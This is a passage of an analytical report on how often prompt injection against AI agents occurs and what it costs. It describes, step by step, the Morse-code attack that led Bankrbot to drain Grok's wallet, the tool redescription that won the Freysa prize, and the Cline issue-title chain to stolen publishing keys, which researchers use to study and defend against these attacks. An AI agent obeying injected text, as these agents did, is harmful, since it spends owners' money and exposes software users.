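Another risk with the maximum 100 points on incidents would need more than 66 points from the voters to overtake it. The project's leaders defended the weighting by saying that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. According to ReversingLabs, they also considered a one-quarter weight for incident data enough to move an entry by a tier where perception and evidence differed widely.

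The weighting worked in the other direction for misinformation, OWASP's term for false or misleading output that people or software rely on. According to Invicti, misinformation had the widest gap on the list between vote and incidents, ranking near the bottom among practitioners and near the top in the incident record. It rose only from ninth place to seventh.

The ranking therefore cannot settle how common prompt injection is. First place mostly reflects what security practitioners worry about. The incident data come closer to measuring frequency, but "incident" includes more than events that harmed somebody. A vulnerability database lists software flaws, which researchers often report before any criminal has used them. OWASP (2026) nevertheless refers in its announcement to "thousands of real-world AI security incidents". If most of the records describe flaws, the low rank of prompt injection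 reflects how people report flaws more than how often attackers succeed.

The classifiers also left out 1,075 records, or 14% of the total, for lack of detail. Prompt injection could be more common among these than among the rest, because a brief record may well omit the injected text and what the agent did after reading it.

### Possible reasons for the low incident count

OWASP attributes the low public count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes its explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." By this reasoning, the public count understates the risk. Invicti goes further and treats the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

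Defence may well explain part of the low count. A company might let its agent read outside mail but not send any, so that a successful injection achieves nothing and there is no incident to report. But OWASP's databases hold successful attacks and known flaws, with no matching record of failed attacks, so the count would be equally low whether defenders had stopped many attempts or nobody had tried. OWASP's argument also means that no count could have been evidence against the vote, since a high one would have confirmed the practitioners' fears and OWASP reads a low one as confirming their hard work.

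Sensitive information disclosure, OWASP's category for systems that reveal personal, financial or otherwise confidential data, is a useful comparison. Practitioners ranked it second, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the vote and the incidents correspond closely in this category. Companies have fought data leaks for far longer than they have fought prompt injection, yet heavy spending has evidently not kept leaks out of the incident record. OWASP could reply that many leaks are accidents, in which a user enters confidential data that later surfaces elsewhere, and that accidents are harder to prevent than attacks, which may be right but needs separate evidence.

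Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If he is right, the models' growing resistance can't explain the low number of successful attacks. Restrictions on what agents can do, which OWASP recommends, might still explain it, but then many injections have probably fooled a model without causing damage. Those cases can't be counted unless companies publish them.

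Attacks may simply be rare. Thieves already have phishing, stolen passwords and ordinary malware, which work against companies that have no agents. Many companies have only recently given agents permissions worth abusing. Invicti points out that every new tool connected to a model gives attackers another way in, but that doesn't show how often they use it. Incident databases cannot replace scans of the public web, which provide separate evidence about attempts.

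Victims may also fail to notice an attack, since Maria may see only an ordinary summary and her provider only an ordinary log. A provider that does find the flaw may fix it on its own servers without a public record. Vulnerability databases are also better suited to faults in particular versions of a program than to models' general tendency to follow text they read. A maintainer can list the version of an email program that mishandles an attachment, but may have no faulty version to list when a model followed a polite request.

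Finally, the classifiers may have put prompt injections in other categories. This explanation has better direct evidence than the others. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied security advisories, which are notices of flaws in software packages, on GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers share code. They found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 that mentioned language models or related products. They excluded those for packages that had little to do with language models, then drew 100 at random from the remaining 260.

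Two of the researchers independently assigned each of the 100 advisories to one or more categories from OWASP's 2025 list, then discussed their disagreements. Their initial agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

Prompt injection appeared in 18 advisories, making it the third most common category, after supply chain problems (44) and excessive agency (20). Excessive agency means giving a model more permissions or independence than is safe. Of the 18 advisories, 10 were also labeled as excessive agency and 10 as improper output handling, where software uses a model's output without checking it. Seven had all three labels, so 13 had at least one of the other two.

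In one of the advisories, for example, an attacker's prompt influences the details a model supplies to a tool, the software fails to check them, and the tool runs them as a command. A person could reasonably file this under prompt injection because of how the attack began, under improper output handling because of the missing check, or under excessive agency because of what the tool was allowed to do. If a classifier had to choose one category and always preferred the later steps, as many as 13 of the 18 would drop out of the prompt injection count.

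OWASP's categories overlap in the same way in the 2026 list. In Infosecurity Magazine's summary, excessive agency covers damaging actions taken in response to "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated" output, and injected text can manipulate output. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in 2026, and Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that secures agents, said in OWASP's announcement that the vote and the record agreed most clearly on that category. Some of the excessive agency cases in the record may have begun as injections. OWASP also has a separate list of risks for agents, and it connects prompt injection with six of the ten categories there, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).

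Advisories usually label software flaws using an older system, the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of programming errors. These labels leave out the language model's role. Shifat and colleagues give the example of a flaw in spacy-llm, a package for connecting language models to text-processing software. The advisory correctly labels it as code injection, but the label does not show that prompts and model output were part of the attack route. GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a language model was involved, so the researchers had to read them by hand.

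Their findings cannot be applied directly to OWASP's data. They studied flaws in open-source packages, and none of the 18 advisories is evidence that anyone suffered an attack. OWASP also included a database of AI harms, which probably contains many false answers and few software flaws. Adding such records would lower prompt injection's rank even if every label were correct. Still, the difference between third place and a place outside the top ten suggests that the choice of records and labels explains much of the low count.

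OWASP could test this with fairly little work by having researchers read a few hundred of the 6,639 records, chosen at random, and note how each attack began, what damage followed and whether an attack had taken place at all. This would show how many injections the classifiers had put in other categories, but companies would need to search their own agents' logs to learn how many attacks went unnoticed.

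### How incident databases find their cases

The AI Incident Database relies on submissions from the public and from specialists. Editors review the submissions and group reports of the same event, so ten newspaper articles about the Chevrolet chatbot can count as one incident. Its founders modeled it partly on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each known software flaw a number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The incident database is meant to help people learn from failures and avoid repeating them, and it can do that without a representative sample.

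Researchers at MIT use a language model to classify the database's reports. They warn that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable and that the reports vary in quality and detail. Their classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but they still expect some errors.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news and classify the articles. One entry, *AI Agents' Rapid Adoption Leads to Security Incidents and Risks* (2026), concerns an article about a Microsoft security report. According to the entry's AI-generated summary, real attack campaigns tampered with agents' memories, and the issue was particularly noted in South Korea. A researcher counting entries would count this as one case for February 2026, although it concerns a report about several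 campaigns and the summary identifies no particular victim. The OECD cautions against presenting the monitor's contents as its official view.

Other collections include demonstrations by design. OWASP (2025) says that its round-up for the second quarter of 2025 covers both documented exploits and research that uncovers vulnerabilities, and that the list is not exhaustive. The 36 "incidents and studies" that Nassi and colleagues used for their promptware argument are a similar mixture. The most inclusive collection is an open dataset called *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026), which counts real attacks, published flaws, demonstrations and findings by security testers as incidents. It also draws on two programs that test models for weaknesses, and adds an entry for each type of test. Its release announcement gave its size as 7,725 entries, very close to OWASP's 7,714, but the similar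 totals don't prove that the two collections share records.

This breadth makes sense for a security team that wants to know what could go wrong. But the total includes research as well as real-world cases, so quoting it as a number of attacks is misleading. Each entry in the open dataset has a category field that separates the two.

Counts of vulnerabilities vary just as much with the definition. For *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025), Fluency Security searched the US government's vulnerability database for flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations, leaving out most products that merely had AI features. It found four for 2024, all involving prompt injection, and 13 for the part of 2025 it covered. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts AI-related vulnerabilities more generally and reports over 6,000 since 2018. In some other collections, prompt injection does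 not reach the top ten.

| Source | What it counted | Number of cases | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency Security | Flaws in AI frameworks, 2024 | 4 | All 4 |
| Adversa AI | Selected incidents, 2023 to 2025 | 17 (inferred) | 35.3% |
| Shifat and colleagues | Sampled advisories for packages used with language models | 100 | 18, most with other labels too |
| OWASP | Sortable records of flaws and AI harms | 6,639 | Outside the top ten |

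A larger collection doesn't solve the problem, because the number of recorded incidents depends on several things besides the number of real ones:

**recorded incidents = real incidents × share noticed × share made public × share collected and correctly labelled**

Suppose 1,000 real prompt injection incidents happen in a year. Victims notice 20% of them, which leaves 200. They or the press make 10% of those public, which leaves 20, and a database collects and correctly labels half, so it records 10. The next year another 1,000 incidents happen, but journalists have become more interested in AI agents, and 20% of the noticed cases become public. The database now records 20 incidents, twice as many as the year before, only because coverage increased.

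Press coverage also favours amusing or visible incidents, so a database built from news will overrepresent them. A chatbot that agrees to sell a car for a dollar makes a funny story that is easy to explain and illustrate with screenshots. Thefts from crypto wallets are unusually visible because anyone can inspect the transactions on a public ledger. But a small firm whose assistant leaked a price list to a competitor has good reason to keep quiet, so dull, private cases like this will be undercounted.

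Among the projects in the survey that Help Net Security describes, n8n, a program for automating office tasks, had the most security advisories with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22. These totals partly reflect how many people examine a project and how openly its maintainers publish what they find, so a project with no advisories may be secure or may not have been examined.

Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate without a count of the agents in use, the tasks they carried out, or the outside messages they read. Twenty incidents would be one for every 500 agents if 10,000 were in use, but one for every 500,000 if 10 million were. An incident database contains only failures, so a company cannot use the share involving prompt injection to estimate how likely its own agent is to have such an incident.

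### What company surveys measure

A survey at least has a known number of respondents. If a researcher asks 500 security managers whether their company had an AI security incident in the past year and 150 say yes, the share is 30%. The researcher can repeat the question a year later.

The meaning of the 30% depends on the question and who answers it. One manager may say yes because a filter blocked a suspicious prompt, another because an employee pasted a contract into a public chatbot, and a third because of an actual theft. A company with one minor incident counts the same as a company with a hundred serious ones. Someone whose agent leaked data unnoticed will answer no, so a company that monitors its agents closely can appear less secure than one that never checks.

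Survey results also depend on who responds. Managers who have just dealt with an incident may be more willing to take part, or their lawyers may tell them not to. Many surveys come from companies that sell protection against the risk being surveyed. These companies have a reason to define incidents broadly and to publish the most alarming result, though this doesn't make the answers false.

A survey of this kind counts the respondents who know of something they are willing to call an incident. It does not measure how likely a given agent is to obey an injected instruction, and it cannot provide a loss total unless respondents also report verifiable amounts. OWASP's vote is even less a measure of frequency, since it asked practitioners to rank risks. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident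 data show what has caused harm.

A more useful survey would ask companies whether text from an outsider had caused one of their agents to do something nobody with authority had asked for. It would then ask how the company knew, what the agent did and how much money was lost and not recovered. It would also ask how many agents the company ran and whether anyone reviewed their logs. Some respondents would not know the answers, and the share who didn't would be informative too.

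### The $2.3 billion figure

A much larger figure for losses from prompt injection, $2.3 billion, also circulates. It is attributed to Recorded Future, a company that analyses cyber threats, but the attribution is unverified. Without the original publication, a reader cannot tell which period the total covers, or whether it includes staff time, lost business and the cost of repairs as well as stolen money. It is also unclear whether somebody added up known losses or multiplied a survey result by an estimated number of companies.

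Reaching the $2.3 billion figure would take about 21,700 thefts as large as the one from AIXBT. Even if all 6,639 records that OWASP could sort were thefts by prompt injection, the average loss would have to be about $346,000. Most of those records concern something else, and many probably describe flaws that nobody exploited.

The total could still be right. A few very large thefts could account for much of it, and companies may have hidden many others. But then the total would consist mainly of losses missing from the public record, and whoever calculated it would need to explain how they estimated them. Anyone who wants to use the $2.3 billion in a budget or risk assessment should first check the method in the Recorded Future publication.

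## Money taken from AI agents that control crypto wallets

Thefts of cryptocurrency give firmer loss figures than surveys do, because anyone can check the amounts on a blockchain, a public record of how many tokens (units of value) left an address, where they went and when. A theft stays on that record even if the thief returns the tokens, whereas a company can quietly correct a mistaken bank payment. A wallet signs transfers from an address with a private key, a long secret number. Transfers are quick and hard to reverse. Attackers took about $285 million from the trading platform Drift Protocol in twelve minutes on 1 April 2026, according to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains that once a wallet has signed and sent a transfer, recovery depends on the other parties involved,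 public pressure or law enforcement.

The blockchain records transfers in tokens, so the dollar value of a loss depends on the token price used, which can change within hours for a small token. The blockchain also shows that a wallet signed a transfer, but not why. An injected instruction, a stolen key and a programming error can all leave the same kind of entry, so the amount taken is usually clearer than the cause.

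### The theft of 4 May 2026

Bankr is a service that trades cryptocurrency for people who ask in ordinary English. Users can tag its agent, Bankrbot, in a post on X to have it make a purchase or a transfer. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies to people who tag it. Bankr's developer, known as 0xDeployer, said that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and that the staff of Bankr and xAI do not control the wallet.

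This arrangement works for a person, who decides what to post, but Grok posts in response to strangers, and a post from its account could spend the money in its wallet. *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026), an analysis for the AI testing company Giskard, concludes that anyone who could influence Grok's activity on X effectively controlled the wallet.

The wallet held a large amount of DRB, the token of a project called DebtReliefBot. The attacker took 3 billion DRB, about 3% of the total supply, in an attack with four steps:

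1. The wallet acquired a Bankr Club Membership NFT. An NFT is a unique token, and Bankr used this one as a membership card. MEXC reports that the wallet had only a limited ability to make transfers without it. With it, the wallet could transfer and exchange tokens freely.
2. The attacker posted a message in Morse code on X and asked Grok to translate it.
3. Grok replied in public with the decoded text. It was a plain English request to send the tokens, and it included Bankrbot's tag.
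4. Bankrbot read the reply as a command from the account that controlled the wallet. It sent the tokens to the attacker's address on Base, the blockchain that Bankr uses.

The attacker then sold the tokens and deleted the X account, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

Reports disagree about how the membership token got into the wallet. CryptoSlate writes that it was already there when the attacker found it, and The Insider, a Russian news outlet, repeats this version. Rivera Campos and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* both state that the attacker sent it. If they are right, a stranger was able to expand an agent's permissions by sending it a token. The attacker didn't need to write a program in either version, since sending a token is an ordinary transfer.

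The Morse code probably helped the request past Grok's safety checks. Rivera Campos argues that the message looked harmless to those checks, and a filter looking for requests to move money would have found only dots and dashes. To confirm this, someone would have to show that Grok refused the same request in plain English. CryptoSlate also mentions noisy formatting and possible tricks for joining fragments of text, but by the time its reporters looked for the attacker's post, it was gone.

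Grok translated a message because a user asked it to, which is normally harmless. The more serious failure was in Bankrbot. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, an analysis by Ultra Lab, which makes a prompt scanner, points out that Bankrbot did not distinguish between an order from Grok and a stranger's text that Grok was repeating. It calls this a confused deputy problem, like the one at Tymshare. Grok's account had permission to spend from the wallet, and Bankrbot applied that permission even though the words came from somebody else.

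The theft meets the test for a prompt injection incident because the attacker had no authority over Grok's wallet and his text caused Bankrbot to make a transfer that resulted in a loss. The injection was direct for Grok, because the attacker wrote to it, and indirect for Bankrbot, because the instruction arrived in a post by Grok.

The evidence is strong but incomplete, mainly because the attacker's original post is missing. The transfer is on the public record, and Bankrbot announced it on X. 0xDeployer described the weakness that had let Grok's reply through and said that Bankr had closed it. Ultra Lab quotes a Bankrbot statement that describes the theft as "a prompt injection attack", and MEXC reports that Grok confirmed receiving the instructions in Morse code. Those two statements are weaker evidence, because a language model may have written both, and models' accounts of their own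 actions are often unreliable.

### What the theft cost

Published values for the 3 billion tokens range from $150,000 to $200,000. Rivera Campos gives $150,000 to $174,000, CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database gives about $200,000. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, which has an AI-generated summary, gives both $150,000 to $200,000 and $155,000 to $180,000.

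These sources report the same number of tokens, so the $50,000 difference between their totals comes only from the price they used. The $150,000 total values one DRB at 0.005 cents, and the $200,000 total values it at about 0.0067 cents.

0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had come back and that he would discuss the remaining 20% with the DRB community. Some reports describe the part the attacker kept as an informal bug bounty, which is a reward for finding a security flaw. This gives a net loss of:

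- 0.20 × $150,000 = $30,000 at the lowest value
- 0.20 × $200,000 = $40,000 at the highest

The net loss is less certain than the gross loss. Ultra Lab notes that another outlet, CryptoTimes, reported a full return, which would make the net loss zero, and that it found no confirmation on the blockchain of either a full or an 80% return. Because the attacker had sold the tokens, it is unclear whether "80% of the funds" means 80% of the DRB or 80% of its value in another currency. The sale also disturbed the price of DRB, and a calculation based on the wallet alone leaves out the effect on other holders.

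According to Rivera Campos, the money was returned only after the DRB community identified the attacker. A thief who hid better might have kept all of it. The net loss measures what this theft cost, but a company deciding how much to let its own agent spend should use the gross loss.

### The safeguard that Bankr lost

An earlier version of Bankr's agent would have ignored Grok's reply. 0xDeployer told users that this version had a fixed rule to disregard replies from Grok, written to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another. This simple rule did not depend on a model recognising an injected instruction, but the developers did not carry it over when they later rewrote the agent.

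After the theft, Bankr added a stronger block on Grok's account. It also reminded people who run agents with Bankr wallets of existing controls, such as turning off commands that arrive through replies on X or restricting which internet addresses may use their access keys. CryptoSlate found that Bankr's documentation also described lists of approved recipients. Such a list would have stopped the transfer, but somebody has to switch it on for each wallet. Bankr had created Grok's wallet automatically, and apparently nobody had taken responsibility for its settings.

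*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) uses the theft to argue for checks on the payment itself. A system that records the recipient and the amount can compare them with limits the owner set in advance. If Grok's wallet had had a limit of $1,000 a day, Grok would still have decoded the message and Bankrbot would still have tried to carry it out, but the attacker would have taken at most $1,000 on the first day instead of at least $150,000.

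Bankr may have introduced the lost rule because of an earlier, larger theft. Ultra Lab, citing the website OurCryptoTalk, reports that somebody took about $330,000 in three kinds of token from the same wallet in March 2025, and that Bankr then blocked all commands from Grok. But Ultra Lab's sources describe the method only as "social engineering", and it found no report from Bankr itself about the theft. Ultra Lab also thinks the membership token bypassed the block in 2026, but 0xDeployer, who is in a better position to know, said the block was no longer there.

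### The breach of 14 Bankr wallets

Bankr announced on 19 May 2026, 15 days after the theft from Grok's wallet, that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its wallets. It suspended transfers, token swaps and token launches, and promised to repay all losses. By the next day, several outlets were describing the breach as another prompt injection through Grok.

Nobody has confirmed the total taken in the Bankr attack. The Merkle (2026) puts it at at least $170,000. AMBCrypto's *Bankr attack raises alarm after hackers access 14 crypto wallets* (2026) gives $150,000 for all the victims, but Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that some users lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet. If Bitcoinist is right, AMBCrypto's total is almost certainly too low.

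SlowMist, a blockchain security company that keeps a database of thefts, lists the loss as $440,000. Bitcoinist reports the same number as the amount in three wallets that SlowMist's founder, Yu Xian, had linked to the attacker. Some of that money may have come from other thefts or already belonged to the attacker, so $440,000 may overstate what Bankr's users lost, and "at least $170,000" is the safer figure.

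The evidence for prompt injection comes mostly from one post. On 20 May, Yu Xian wrote that several Bankr users had lost money to a social engineering attack on the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. He credited this explanation to a reply from Bankrbot's own account and added that the attack appeared to target the two agents. The Merkle and Bitcoinist both rely on Yu Xian, and SlowMist's database entry repeats the same explanation with the detail about Morse code, so all three accounts trace back to Bankrbot's reply.

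Bankr uses that account for company announcements, and Bankrbot uses it to answer people automatically. A language model may therefore have written the reply, though a person at Bankr may equally have done so. The theft of 4 May had been widely reported, and a model asked why Bankr wallets were losing money could easily have explained that earlier case instead. Bankr's signed announcement gave no cause for the breach.

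Other evidence fits stolen keys better than a misled agent. One victim, the technology entrepreneur Austen Allred, lost the ether in a wallet connected to an AI assistant project, but the attacker didn't take the memecoins there (tokens that trade mainly on a joke or a trend). Allred said there was no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account, which suggested to him that the attacker had obtained the private keys some other way. Bankr told victims to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones on a clean device and check their computers and phones for malware.

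This advice would make little sense if the only problem were that Bankrbot acted on instructions from Grok. Fixing the agent would then make the old wallets safe again, and until then a new wallet connected to it would be just as exposed. But Bankr gave the advice before it had finished investigating, and a careful company might tell people to replace their keys whatever it suspected.

The method used on 4 May also does not explain how the attacker reached other people's money. Grok's reply could empty Grok's wallet because Grok's account controlled it. Grok's account did not control Allred's wallet, so a second attack through Grok would also have needed a flaw that let one account spend from another's wallet. By then, Bankr had also said that it had blocked Grok's account more firmly. Someone may have found a way around both obstacles, but nobody has described one.

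The Merkle treats the breach as part of a trend and mentions a similar attack on another platform, Echo, a day earlier. SlowMist attributes the Echo theft to an administrator's leaked private key, with no agent involved.

The breach was a real theft, but the evidence does not show that injected text caused it. Its only established connection with the theft from Grok's wallet is that both happened at Bankr in the same month. It should not be counted as a prompt injection incident unless Bankr publishes logs, or at least an explanation written by an identifiable person.

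The net loss is also unknown. Bankr promised to compensate users from its treasury, which would cover the victims' losses but shift them to Bankr. The total loss would fall only if someone recovered money from the attacker.

### Freysa, a game in which theft was the point

Freysa was an AI agent that guarded a prize in a public game. Its one rule was never to approve a transfer out of its wallet, and people paid a rising fee for the chance to talk it into breaking that rule. The game opened on 22 November 2024, and about a week later a player won 13.19 ether, then worth about $47,000. According to Ultra Lab, 195 players had made 482 attempts by then.

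The winner claimed to open a new administrative session, then falsely described `approveTransfer`, the tool that released the money, as a tool for accepting incoming money. Finally, the winner offered to donate $100. Under that description, approving the donation did not break the rule and even seemed to serve the rule's purpose. Freysa called the tool, which paid out the prize.

Freysa is better understood as a demonstration of direct injection than as an incident. Real money moved, but the organisers had invited people to attack the agent and had offered the money as the prize. The same message would count as an incident if someone used it to empty a customer's wallet.

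Most thefts become known only when they succeed, but the Freysa game also recorded the failures. One of 482 attempts succeeded, or about 0.2%. This shows that an agent can refuse hundreds of times and still lose everything. It is not a compliance rate in the usual sense, because the players used different wordings, some were surely more skilled than others, and the game ended at the first success. Each attempt at Freysa cost money, and the price kept rising, so players had a reason to stop that an attacker who can email an assistant for free does not have.

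Ultra Lab attributes the result to the organisers putting the rule only in the text that the model read. The tool itself would pay out whenever the model called it. If a separate program had refused every outgoing transfer, no wording could have released the money. The organisers' design would be reckless in a bank, but they had a good reason for it, because the game could not have had a winner if every transfer were blocked.

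### Lobstar Wilde, an agent that gave away too much

Lobstar Wilde was an agent with its own X account and a wallet on the Solana blockchain. Its builder, Nik Pash, had been head of AI at Cline, which makes a coding tool. On 22 February 2026, a stranger told the agent that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and asked for 4 SOL, Solana's currency, worth about $320. The agent instead sent him 52,439,283 LOBSTAR, about 5% of the total supply of a memecoin associated with the agent.

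Ultra Lab values the transfer at about $250,000 when it happened and about $441,000 a few days later, after the token had risen. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* gives Pash's own estimate of about $450,000. The stranger made only about $40,000, because there were few buyers and his own sales pushed the price down. Multiplying a token's price by the number of tokens can therefore give far more than anyone could sell them for. The value given for the stolen DRB may also be too high, since the attacker sold about 3% of the supply at once.

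Pash blamed a tool error that had forced the agent to restart its session. Ultra Lab suspects a mistake with units as well. A blockchain stores token amounts as whole numbers without a decimal point, and software has to scale them before showing them to a person. If the agent confused the two forms, it could have sent about 1,000 times as much as it intended. The arithmetic fits this explanation quite well:

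- 52,439,283 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 52,439 tokens
- 52,439 tokens at the price on the day ≈ $250

That is close to the $320 the stranger had asked for. But *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* reports that the agent sent all the LOBSTAR it had, and a slip of exactly three decimal places would have produced its entire balance only by coincidence. The restart may be a better explanation, because an agent that had lost track of its holdings could send everything while trying to send a small gift. No public account of the transfer establishes which explanation is correct.

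Under either explanation, the main cause was the agent's error rather than prompt injection. The stranger openly asked for a modest sum, without hiding an instruction or pretending to have authority. If Pash allowed the agent to give small gifts, the request was normal and the agent mishandled it. If he did not, the story about the uncle got the agent to do something it should have refused, but the request accounts for only $320 of the $250,000 loss, or about 0.13%, and the agent's error accounts for the rest.

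A limit on payments would have stopped this transfer too, whatever caused it.

### The losses compared

The table includes the reported theft of March 2025 because it would be the largest linked to prompt injection, but the evidence for it is poor. The table leaves out AIXBT, whose maintainer blamed a breach of its dashboard, and ElizaOS, where researchers demonstrated a flaw without stealing anything.

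| Case | Date | Gross loss | Net loss | Evidence for injection | Did the attacker need code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa | November 2024 | About $47,000, as a prize | None, since the organisers offered the money | Strong, but the attack was invited | No |
| Grok's wallet, earlier report | March 2025 | About $330,000 | Unknown | Weak: one secondary report of "social engineering" | Unknown |
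| Lobstar Wilde | 22 February 2026 | About $250,000 | No return reported | Weak: probably the agent's own error | No |
| Grok's wallet | 4 May 2026 | $150,000 to $200,000 | $30,000 to $40,000 | Strong, though the original post is gone | No |
| 14 Bankr wallets | Announced 19 May 2026 | At least $170,000 | Unknown; Bankr promised compensation | Weak: one reply from Bankrbot's account | Unknown |

Gross losses across these incidents total nearly $1 million, but there is good evidence of prompt injection only for the theft of 4 May. That theft took $150,000 to $200,000, and the loss was perhaps $40,000 after returns.

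These sums are small for cryptocurrency theft. A page of SlowMist's database from May 2026 lists 20 thefts totaling about $44.2 million. The breach of 14 Bankr wallets accounts for about 1% of that, even at SlowMist's high estimate of $440,000. Fortune (2026) reported in August that attackers had carried out 207 crypto attacks in six months.

People were also stealing cryptocurrency without exploiting flaws in code long before AI agents. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026), a study of four years of thefts, found that attacks on people and their credentials caused 65.6% of losses in 2023, 74.6% in 2024 and 70.8% in 2025. In the largest theft, attackers phished the people who approved payments at the exchange Bybit into signing a disguised change, and took more than $1.4 billion. The 4 May attack was new in that the attacker deceived an agent and no person had to approve anything.

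### Why these cases may not represent other agents

Crypto thefts are probably overrepresented among known incidents because they are easier to notice than quiet leaks. Their share of known losses therefore shows little about where most losses occur.

Wallets also attract thieves more than most things an agent controls. The attacker who took the DRB could sell it at once, whereas someone who steals a contract has to find a buyer. Some websites already carry hidden text that asks visiting agents for payments, and an attacker gains most from such text if the agent can pay immediately and nobody can cancel the payment. Banks and card companies can often delay, investigate or reverse a suspicious transfer, so the same trick might succeed as often against an agent with a company credit card but cause a smaller net loss.

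Bankr's design was also unusual. Anyone on X could write to Grok, and Bankrbot accepted Grok's public replies as orders to spend money. A company's purchasing agent may also read messages from strangers, but it would not normally treat another chatbot's public posts as instructions from its owner, or gain new powers when a stranger sent it a membership card.

An injection could also do more damage elsewhere than in a crypto wallet. A hospital's agent may have access to records that would do far more than $200,000 of harm if they leaked, and a manufacturer's agent may be able to halt production. No public ledger would show the cost of either. The crypto losses therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on what an injection could cost elsewhere.

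Outside the Freysa game, nobody recorded the failed attempts on these wallets, but *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) ran a small test of how often wallet agents obey injected text. It gave ten tasks to a wallet agent, once using Claude Opus 5.5 and once using Claude Haiku, a smaller model. Six of the tasks contained injected text. Opus obeyed it in one of the six, and Haiku tried to obey it in three.

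Haiku and Opus both ignored a false invoice and a fake trading pool. Opus also declined two injections that Haiku tried to follow. One offered free tokens as a ploy to drain the wallet, and the other was a request for ownership of a contract. A safety filter in the software around the model blocked both of Haiku's attempts. The only attack that misled both models was a false address in documentation for a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. Each agent proposed to deposit money there.

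Twelve attempts are far too few for a reliable rate, and the researchers had truthfully told the agents that they were working on a test blockchain, so the agents may have been more careful than they would be with real money. Still, most of the injections failed, which may be one reason so few thefts of this kind have come to light. The researchers also compared defences against the fake bridge. Their guard, which checks a transaction against fixed rules before the wallet signs it, blocked the deposit, and so did a simple list of approved recipients. In a scripted version of the same attack, they tried two versions of a language model judge instead, and both approved the payment.

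## Attacks on AI coding tools and the software they publish

An attacker who misleads a coding agent may be able to change software that thousands of other people install, whereas one who steals from an agent's wallet can take only what is in it. Companies rarely publish what attacks on coding agents cost them, so the best available measures of harm are the number of computers affected, the passwords and keys exposed, and the work of repairing the damage.

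### Why coding agents are exposed

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on an open-source project, which is often a bug report, or a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. Most projects also use packages, which are code written by other people. JavaScript programmers usually get theirs from a public library called npm. A coding agent that helps maintain a project may read the issues, pull requests and packages, and it can often run programs from a command line.

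Many projects also let automated jobs on GitHub test their code and publish new versions. A job that publishes needs a publishing key, a long password that proves to npm or another distributor that the release comes from the project. Anyone who copies the key can publish under the project's name, and many users' computers install updates automatically.

An email that misleads Maria's assistant may harm Maria and her contacts, but an attacker who misleads a project's agent with a bug report and reaches the publishing key can harm every user of the project. Most of those users have never seen the report.

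### Cline: from a bug report to an altered release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that programmers use inside an editor or from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an automated job to sort incoming bug reports. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, explains that the job started Claude whenever anyone opened an issue, and that Claude could run shell commands. The job copied the issue's title directly into Claude's instructions.

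The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the flaw within days. In *Clinejection* (2026), which he published under the name adnanthekhan, he describes how an attacker could get from the title of a bug report to Cline's publishing keys:

1. The attacker opens an issue with a title that presents the installation of a helper program as a necessary step before sorting the report.
2. Claude installs the program. npm packages can contain a script that runs during installation, so the attacker's code starts before Claude has a chance to inspect it.
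3. The sorting job has no publishing keys, but it shares a cache with the job that publishes a test version of Cline every night. A cache is a store of files that jobs reuse to save time. The attacker's code fills it with more than 10 GB of junk, which makes GitHub delete the older files, and then puts altered files in their place.
4. The nightly job loads the altered files. They copy its publishing keys and send them to the attacker.
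5. The attacker uses a key to publish a new version of Cline.

The injected text is needed only to get the first program installed, and conventional code carries out the rest of the attack. Cline had limited the sorting job's permissions on GitHub, and the job could not change the project's code, but the developers had overlooked the shared cache. The keys for publishing the nightly version also worked for publishing the main one.

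Khan tested the first two stages on a copy of the project, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran his code in every attempt. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company three more times but got no useful answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes.

While replacing its keys, Cline deleted the wrong npm key and left the exposed one working. npm's management page showed no active keys, so the replacement seemed complete. The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working keys for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had replaced them all.

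At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the old npm key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It stayed up for about eight hours. Cline found the program itself identical to the previous version. Apart from the new version number, the only change was an added line that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that the users had not asked for.

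### Which links in the Cline case are proven

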